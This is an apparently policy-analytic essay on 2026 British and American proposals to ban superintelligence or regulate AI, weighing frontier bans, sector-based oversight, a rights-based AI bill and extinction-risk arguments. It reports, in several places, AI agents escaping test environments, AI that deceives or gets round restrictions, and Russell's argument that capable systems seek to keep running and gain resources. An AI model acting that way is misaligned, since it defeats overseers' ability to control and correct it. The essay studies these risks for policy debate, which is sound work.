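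After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Like Sobel's bill, the American bill would commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban, with export controls as one of its tools.

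The bill attracted some support from inside the industry. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

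Some others who worry about superintelligence did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that his group wanted "a more measured approach". The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump had described superintelligence as something for the United States to win, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it first.

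### Would either ban act in time?

A legal definition of superintelligence has to cover a system before it becomes dangerous, because afterwards there may be nobody able to enforce the law. Suppose a developer has a model that does most AI research unaided, from proposing experiments and writing code to training new models and selecting the best. It has never hacked anyone, and it cannot design a weapon or run a company. But its successors may improve so quickly that people cannot check them. Strasburger called this process an intelligence explosion, and researchers also call it recursive self-improvement.

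The example is close to current practice. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

The two bills would apply to such a model in different ways:

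| | Sobel's bill, in ControlAI's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | A system that can seriously damage British security through its ability to defeat or get round the authorities | A system that beats people in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| What a prosecutor would have to prove about the system | That it is dangerous to the state | That it is more capable than people, or dangerous to humanity |
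| Rule on automated AI research | A ban on pursuing it as a goal, unless a person approves each material stage in advance | A ban on any system with the capacity for it |
| Longest prison term | Life | 20 years |

Neither definition of superintelligence clearly covers the research model. ControlAI's draft would cover it only once it, or a successor, could defeat the authorities, and by then the danger the law is meant to prevent would already exist. The second half of the American definition has the same defect and sets an even higher threshold. The first half could apply earlier, because a system might beat people at most tasks while remaining harmless. But AI research is only one domain, and a model could be superb at it while being mediocre at law, medicine and everything else. Whether the first half applied would also depend on how a court divided human thought into domains.

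The drafters respond by regulating precursors. According to Reason, the American bill bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six listed traits, the first of which is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The research model would be illegal as soon as it had that capacity. The temporary pause would probably apply to it even earlier, if its training passed 10^25 operations, because a developer can count those before knowing what the model can do.

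ControlAI's draft could apply even earlier, when the developer adopted the goal of automating its research. However, the ban covers only AI that acts with "material autonomy", and a system lacks this if a person has specified or approved the objectives and methods before each material stage. A developer might therefore comply by having an employee approve plans that the model wrote and the employee barely understood. The draft's rules on precursor skills disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its rule on automated research has no such wording. Without it, the most important restriction in the draft would be easy to evade.

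A strict rule has the opposite problem, because it covers systems that people already use and value. Reason points out that Sanders and Casar said in September that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and get round restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are traits listed in the bill. By their own description, then, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have. Its criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intention.

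The other traits Roll Call describes include the ability to deceive people and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive would cover Cicero, Meta's AI that plays the board game *Diplomacy*. A model that understands viruses well enough to help develop a vaccine may also know enough to help someone design a bioweapon.

ControlAI's draft is less sweeping in one respect, because it would still allow people to possess and use an existing model that had a precursor skill. Work designed to improve that skill, however, would be a crime. A security company that trained an AI agent to find holes in its clients' networks would risk prosecution, since an agent that can break in with permission can usually also break in without it. The draft would also require developers to manage harmless abilities that are likely to improve a forbidden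 skill. The obvious example is programming, which is among the most valuable things current models do, because better programmers tend to make better hackers.

The drafters have tried to limit the harm a ban could do. Under ControlAI's draft, the burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk, and the home secretary must explain to Parliament why the precautions restrict no more than necessary. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Responding to the announcement, ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, said that more capable AI could speed up those breakthroughs and that banning advances would be "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). The disagreement is partly about fact. Patients would lose little from a ban on the most capable general systems if specialised models can produce most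 of the medical benefits, as ControlAI's campaign implies, but they could lose a great deal if the benefits come from general models that are good at research.

In November, Casar moved towards a narrower law. He posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on that subject alone should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Such a bill could leave hacking tools and medical models to other laws. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so a skinny bill would have to set a legal limit on AI's share of that work.

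## The case for existing law and voluntary cooperation

British ministers have preferred to regulate how people use AI and rely on developers' cooperation for the rest, rather than govern how companies build it, as a law like Casar's would. Their best argument starts with existing law, which a bank breaks if it unfairly refuses a loan, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. Regulators who understand banking or medicine already enforce such laws, and a new AI regulator would often duplicate their work with less knowledge. The developers of frontier models are mostly foreign, and they let British scientists test those models though no statute requires it. A new law might jeopardize this cooperation, and it could not stop anyone from building the same models elsewhere.

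### How the government's position has changed

In December 2025 the technology department told critics that existing rules already regulated AI, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers much the same in January. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had to be more specific when he gave evidence to MPs and peers on 25 February. According to the transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he also began by saying that existing law applies to AI as it does to older statistical methods. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system before release if they found serious risks, he could name only the conditions that a 2025 data law sets for automated decisions. He said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release.

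The Labour MP Chi Onwurah then asked whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan replied that he had not seen a review of AI as a whole. His department had found one gap, which was that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots, and had sought a power to close it. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for other gaps. The government may have been right that existing law covers most of AI, but it had not done the analysis needed to show this.

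By 8 July he had a stronger argument, which appears in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had used a statute to get access to unreleased models. He said Britain was the only such country with this access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He attributed this to the state's expertise and asked why Britain should abandon a method that worked, though he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory basis for AISI.

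Other countries' lack of access cannot show that statutes fail if none of those countries has tried one. In October Narayan also reported that ministers had been working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" for AISI, so the voluntary arrangement may have been fragile even without a law.

Narayan told the July hearing that human extinction was a low-probability scenario but serious enough to prepare for. He said Britain could not stop the release of American models or of Chinese ones that anyone can download, so it should concentrate on withstanding any harm they cause. Two pilot schemes, for example, used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments. Better defences would help against hackers whether or not Parliament regulated developers, so they are a weak reason to choose between defence and regulation.

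In September the UK government refused to back Alex Sobel's bill, although it was exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of a *Guardian* report. The government also rejected an emergency "kill switch", arguing that dangerous models would still be available abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC.

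Narayan also told Labour's party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought he was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners but probably commits no crime, and a rich enough company could buy licences. The government is also trying to end the shortage of data centres. In July Narayan had told MPs that its programme for building them had supported more than £28 billion of private investment.

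On 1 October Narayan was still looking for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Eleven days later he told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said he would not look to law alone. His model was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in factories, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. This is a good argument for expertise, but the 1833 Act also gave the inspectors a legal right to enter factories, and AISI has no comparable right to examine a company's models.

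The government then moved some way towards such a right. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would consult the industry and settle the details in later regulations. Smith (2026), who criticises the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. The power could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used the developer's model. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) records that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November. The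 power still depends on the model being used in an essential service, which fits the government's approach. But if Smith is right, it would also let ministers give orders directly to developers.

By then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published its report, which found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law in a BBC interview. He said a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He added that getting rid of the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main fear was that Britain would lose access to the best models. Officials also worried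 that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

According to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), Reynolds still described Britain's system as sector-based oversight. But Reynolds mostly argued that a new law would cost too much, whereas the government's main point in December 2025 had been that existing law already dealt with AI.

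### Regulating uses and not the technology

In 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng made the best-known argument for regulating only the uses of AI when he opposed a Californian bill on frontier models. He wrote that an electric motor is a technology, while a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. If the law held motor makers responsible for the bombs, they would stop making useful motors. Similarly, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything that customers will do with it. A hospital that uses the model to read scans knows what harm a mistake could do, and so does the regulator that inspects the hospital.

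The trade body techUK supported this approach in 2023 but asked the government to improve the regulators' expertise and coordination. Ministers had admitted in 2021, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, that separate regulators might contradict each other or duplicate work. Narayan told the human rights committee in February that he worried offenders would automate faster than regulators. The government had set up a fund to help regulators catch up, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, was hiring many more machine learning engineers.

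However, most regulated products face rules at several stages of their life. A drug company needs permission to run a trial and again to sell the drug, and must then report side effects. Separate rules govern the doctors who prescribe it. A new model of car needs approval before it goes on sale, its owner must have it inspected as it ages, and its driver needs a licence. Even electric motors must meet safety standards, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines in February, and Narayan replied that it was much more like the internet. But unlike the internet, every frontier model has a developer who can test it before release.

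Ng's argument is strongest against making developers liable for whatever their customers do. It is much weaker against requiring them to test their own products, and it does not cover harm during development, such as the escapes of summer 2026. The government has also departed from the principle by accepting some rules on the technology. Narayan said that developers would face a distinct criminal liability over models that can create child sexual abuse material, and the copyright law he relied on at the party conference restricts how developers train a model. A general duty to test would be harder to write than these rules, because people disagree about which abilities are dangerous.

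### Rules that go out of date

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The EU then "scrambled to modify" the text to cover such systems, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In May 2026 the EU postponed some of the enforcement deadlines, according to the newsletter article *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026). Narayan has made a similar case against static rules and prefers schemes such as the AI Growth Lab, in which firms would try out new products with some regulations relaxed.

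Existing law goes out of date too. The Online Safety Act became law in 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT appeared, and still left out some chatbots. Legislators can reduce the problem by putting a broad duty in the statute and leaving technical details to a regulator. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator of this kind, but Parliament would then have less control over what the rules require. Smith makes this complaint about the October amendment, which the government introduced so late that members had little chance to examine it.

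### Investment and access to models

If complying with a country's law would cost a foreign company more than it could earn there, the company may not sell there. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets, so the risk is greater for Britain than for the EU. An article in Fortune (2025) blamed European and British regulation for the late arrival of OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini and several other products. Smith adds that British defenders would be worse off if attackers were first to get AI tools that can find software flaws. In October somebody used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites.

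*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused most of the delays that were due to regulation, and Britain kept that law in largely the same form after Brexit. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, although its duties for general-purpose models had applied for less than a year when the data ended. One of the researchers, John Lidiard, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers in both places should take the risk of delay seriously.

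The study therefore supports part of the government's case, because it shows that companies hold models back because of regulation. But Britain had no frontier AI law in those eight years, and the delays came mainly from the kind of general law that ministers cite as proof that AI is already regulated. More than nine in ten models still arrived on time.

Nobody seems to have measured how a frontier AI law affects investment. The nearest evidence again concerns the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture capital deals for EU technology firms then fell relative to deals for American firms. But the GDPR applies to almost every business that holds personal data, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a law covering a handful of developers.

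The possible gains from AI are large enough that even small effects of regulation matter. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. The committee uses these estimates to argue for more regulation, reasoning that people will not adopt AI they distrust. It may be right, but it offers no measurement of how much trust a law would create.

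Britain can also lose access through decisions made in Washington. In July the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks, although Britain had passed no law that might have provoked it. The Trump administration began as a strong opponent of AI regulation. Vice-President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry, and according to CSIS, the federal government actively opposed American states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. A British law might therefore have angered the White House as well as the companies.

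That danger may have lessened. Jordamøn reports that in May 2026 the US administration moved towards mandatory evaluation of frontier models, after eighteen months of opposing regulation. If American law required these evaluations, a British law that accepted the results would add little to the companies' costs.

### Lives lost to delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, because people would die waiting for any cures AI would find. He called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

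The net loss of life from such a law depends on how long it delays AI and what the delay achieves. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year and a law held it back by six months. The delay would lead to 500,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 16,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that Andreessen needs to argue that the risk is negligible or that a delay would not reduce it. His argument is stronger against an indefinite pause, which could lead to millions of deaths, than against a few weeks of testing.

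### Whether regulation favours the largest firms

Much of the cost of complying with a law is the same for companies of any size. A £5 million safety assessment would hardly affect Google but might force a start-up to close. In 2023 OpenAI called for the government to license powerful frontier models, according to CSIS. Ng and Andreessen suspected that big companies wanted rules that would keep competitors out. Andreessen compared these companies to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere Baptists campaigned for it. The largest firms also have better access to the ministers who would write the rules.

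Small companies often build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. Narayan told MPs in July that he wanted a child in his constituency to be able to create AI software for almost nothing, as open-source programs had made possible before. A law that made developers afraid to release open models could prevent this even if it exempted every start-up.

A law that covers only a handful of frontier developers would avoid much of this problem, because the largest companies would bear the direct costs. But it would need a way to identify them. A fixed compute threshold, like the 10^25 operations in the Sanders-Casar bill, would cover more companies, including smaller ones, as computing became cheaper, unless someone could raise it.

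## The case for a general AI law built on rights and present harms

Some legislators want binding AI law for reasons that don't depend on AI escaping human control. Lord Chris Holmes' *AI Regulation Report* (2025) gives examples of the people they have in mind. A worker gets a call that seems to come from the boss, transfers £200,000 and loses the money. A benefit claimant loses universal credit, possibly through an algorithm's mistake, and cannot find out how officials decided or where to appeal. A graduate who never gets an interview fears that shortlisting software is discriminating against her.

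Fraud and discrimination are already illegal, so ministers could reply that these people need better enforcement, not a new law. That reply is reasonable for the fraud, since a thief would ignore the new law too, but it is weak for the graduate, who cannot use equality law if she never learns that software rejected her.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings before publishing its report in September 2026. The report concentrates on three rights: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and an effective remedy (a way to get a wrong put right). The committee heard of AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, flagged workers for discipline without good cause, and scanned faces in public without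 consent. It also heard of people using AI to make sexualised deepfakes of women and girls.

Officials and employers violated people's rights long before they had AI. The committee thinks AI makes this worse because often nobody can explain a system's results, and the people affected may not know that anyone used one. A faulty model can also harm more people than a prejudiced manager can, because it can affect applicants to every company that buys it.

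Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the seller built it on a model from a larger developer. The software marks down women who took time out to raise children. If a rejected applicant discovers this and sues, she will probably sue the employer, who cannot see how the model works. The committee says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. It wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

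The committee would therefore have the law cover the whole supply chain. A law limited to frontier developers would miss many of the committee's examples, such as software for recognising faces or profiling prisoners, which usually does one job and needs far less computing power than a frontier model. Covering only employers and public bodies would leave out the companies that made the important design choices.

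Six months before the committee reported, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered, on the government's behalf, a written question about digital rights. She said Britain already complies with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026). But that Act binds public authorities, so it helps a prisoner more than someone applying for a job at a private company.

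At least 13 British regulators deal with some aspect of AI, but none works on AI alone, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which summarises the committee's findings, adds that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or stop their release. The committee wants a single independent body, set up by statute, that would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish offenders. The body could also take systems off the market, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

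Such a body would need money as well as powers. The communications, data protection and equality regulators warned in evidence in February 2026 that statutory powers alone would not be enough, and a lack of resources was identified at the hearing as the greatest obstacle. Without money to hire engineers for the new regulator, the committee's bill could change little even if Parliament passed it in full.

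The bill would sort AI systems by risk. Tools that help with shopping or planning a party would face light requirements. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Everyone who designed, developed or deployed one would also have to take steps to prevent unacceptable harm, depending on their role and the gravity of the risk. Organisations would have to disclose when and why they were using AI in ways that significantly affect people. Dividing duties by role partly answers Andrew Ng's objection to regulating the technology, because developers would be responsible for their own precautions and not for everything their customers did.

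The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, says no country has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. The committee nonetheless suggests the EU's AI Act as a starting point for defining the duties. The committee would put broad principles in the statute and details in codes of practice to keep the law up to date.

### A ban that starts from rights

The committee also wants to prohibit some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. Rijo quotes another recommendation, to prohibit very powerful systems, "such as Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence", that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. The committee agreed its report on 9 September, the day after Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence.

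Sobel's ban would protect the security of the state, while the committee's is meant to prevent very serious risks to human rights. The committee would hold a public consultation on exactly what to prohibit. Parliament's summary of the report lists subliminal techniques, profiling and biometric data as possible subjects for a ban and does not mention superintelligence. A minister could therefore accept the rest of the report and leave the hardest prohibition to the consultation.

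Several rights campaigners also worry about extinction. Lord Alton, who chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights for much of its AI inquiry, wrote that he had quoted Stephen Hawking's and Geoffrey Hinton's existential warnings to put the committee's work in context (Alton, *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2025). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity" (New Vision, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief*, 2026). He thought that an AI that escapes its test environment is too powerful, and that delay in governing AI benefits only the technology companies, their owners and their enablers.

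### The Lords committee that thought the fears exaggerated

An earlier parliamentary inquiry, by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee under the Conservative Baroness Stowell of Beeston, was much less worried. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), came out in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. According to Decision Marketing's *Govt’s AI apocalypse fears ‘put UK tech goldrush at risk’*, the report called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. These included cyber attacks, terrorist content, disinformation and images of child sexual abuse.

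The peers were at least as concerned about lost opportunities. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) records their view that ministers took too narrow a view of AI safety, and that Britain might fall behind and depend on foreign technology firms. They also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control.

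The committee wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, although opponents of frontier regulation can quote its word "exaggerated". It thought catastrophe unlikely but did not rule it out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the peers said dangerous capabilities might spread rapidly and uncontrollably, and that early warning indicators were lacking. Their report is weak evidence about the risk today because they wrote it more than two years before AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026.

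Under a new chair, Baroness Keeley, the same committee has since called for further legislation on AI developers, this time to protect writers, musicians and artists. Its report of 6 March 2026 urged ministers to reject a broad exception that would let companies mine copyrighted works for commercial AI, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). The peers also wanted a statutory duty on developers to be transparent. They blamed widespread unlicensed use of protected works and limited transparency, rather than outdated copyright law, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). A novelist who cannot find out whether a company trained a model on her book is in much the same position as the graduate who cannot find out why she was rejected.

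### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The Lords committee's warning about distraction was a common complaint. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial. The complaint could mean that people who read about extinction worry less about bias or fraud, or that institutions with limited time and money spend them on the wrong problem.

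In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how serious they would be.

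The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so a few would probably look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment found a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3. That makes a fall of 0.42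 unlikely among Americans, but the researchers did not repeat the test on Britons.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. But they measured the effect of reading the headlines once, and participants could rate themselves as worried about everything at the same time. A legislature has limited time, and a day spent on one bill cannot be spent on another. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but think it leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes made a similarly limited claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

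Peers certainly have little time. They debated the 2024 Lords report more than nine months after its publication, with a general election in between, as Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records. But extinction does not seem to take up much of legislators' attention. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by committees in American states, found that 44 per cent discussed misinformation, 27 per cent mentioned problems such as relying too much on AI, and none addressed AI pursuing its own goals. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, where lost jobs and incomes made up 53 per cent of the discussion of threats. Because it covers only debates about work, it cannot show how often those parliaments discuss extinction.

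British legislation also gives the distraction charge little support. Ministers took a power to make rules on AI in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, mainly to deal with illegal content, but they never introduced the frontier bill they had promised. If worries about extinction had dominated the government's legislative programme, ministers would more likely have introduced the frontier bill and not taken the power.

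The charge is more plausible about money and expertise. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if people define AI safety as preventing future catastrophes, research on present harms automatically loses priority and governments stop consulting the experts on it. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Britain already has something like this division. AISI's specialists concentrate on serious security risks, while the regulators responsible for discrimination and privacy say they need more money. But nobody has shown that the equality regulator would have received AISI's budget if ministers had not been concerned about extinction.

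### One bill or two

A frontier law and a rights law could share several clauses. Both could require developers to assess their most powerful models before release, and both would need a regulator with the power to inspect companies and stop dangerous systems. They could also share a definition of human control. The rights committee says that having a person present in an automated decision does not in itself amount to meaningful involvement. ControlAI's draft needs a similar rule to close the loophole in its ban on automated AI research.

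Even so, the committee's system would leave a gap, because it requires approval only before a company supplies or deploys a high-risk system, and the agents that escaped in 2026 were still in testing or development. Only the duty of due diligence, which also covers design and development, would clearly have applied to them. Campaigners who fear loss of control would want the shared bill to regulate internal testing explicitly.

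The two groups disagree most about specialised AI. ControlAI would not restrict it, whereas the rights committee would make some specialised systems among the most heavily regulated. A bill that covered both frontier AI and these specialised systems would lose the support of anyone who had signed up believing that only a handful of companies would be affected.

They also compete over which law should come first. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s legislative strategy for AI right* recommends presenting a narrow safety bill as only the first part of what is needed. Rights campaigners have reason to fear that the second part would never follow. The government had described the promised bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and in October 2025 a witness told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the bill was likely to be too narrow to do much about systems such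 as ChatGPT.

Supporters of a frontier law, by contrast, fear that a general AI bill would spend years in consultation while the most capable models improved. Ministers reportedly dropped plans for a short bill in favour of a comprehensive one in 2025, but have introduced neither.

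## Whether the risk of extinction is a sound basis for law

Supporters of a general AI law can point to people whom AI has already harmed. Nobody can do that for extinction, so legislators who fear it have to reason their way to a law. Put together from their speeches and bills, the argument runs:

1. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. They may succeed soon.
3. A superintelligent system could pursue goals that nobody intended.
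4. People might then be unable to stop it.
5. If it killed everyone or took away humanity's power for good, nobody could undo the loss.
6. So the state must act before there is proof that this will happen.

The risk of extinction justifies a law only if the law would make extinction less likely, by enough to outweigh the law's drawbacks. Some opponents dispute only that a law would do this. Lord Markham, for example, opposed a one-sided moratorium in the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, although he accepted, as Parallel Parliament records, that knowledgeable people put the risk at about 10 per cent.

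Many people doubt that companies will build superintelligence soon, though hardly anyone denies that they are trying. Lord Tarassenko told the same debate that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, considers language only a small part of intelligence and expects superintelligence to take a long time. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, reports that in a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But companies also invent new methods, so superintelligence could still arrive soon even if those members are right about scaling.

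LeCun is also the best-known critic of the premise about unintended goals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study that weighs extinction risk against economic growth, links him to a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI" and puts his estimate of the risk below 0.01 per cent.

The usual argument that AI systems could pursue unintended goals comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it applies even if the systems are not conscious or malicious. Developers give a system an objective that leaves out some things people care about. If the system pursues the objective well, it will often push whatever was left out to an extreme. A system told only to cut a factory's costs, for example, might poison the river. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

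The research group AI Impacts put this argument to machine learning researchers in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). About 58 per cent called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field, while 18 per cent thought it was unimportant or not a real problem. But 40 per cent thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 27 per cent thought it was more valuable.

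Lord Patel doubted that people would be unable to stop such a system. He said it "cannot be beyond the ingenuity of humans" to try to control what they build. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object mainly to basing restrictive laws on the possibility of catastrophe. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify limiting what people may do.

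### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent progress has weakened the case that superintelligence must be far away. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups had also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests.

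AI researchers made similar mistakes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in late 2023 researchers' combined forecast was that AI would need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. AI systems were proving such theorems by 2026. But mathematicians can check a proof, and success in mathematics does not show that a system could run a company or defeat an army.

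AI is doing a growing share of AI research, which could also bring superintelligence sooner. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is the best measurement so far, but it covers only one company and well-specified tasks, so it makes early arrival more plausible but doesn't establish a date.

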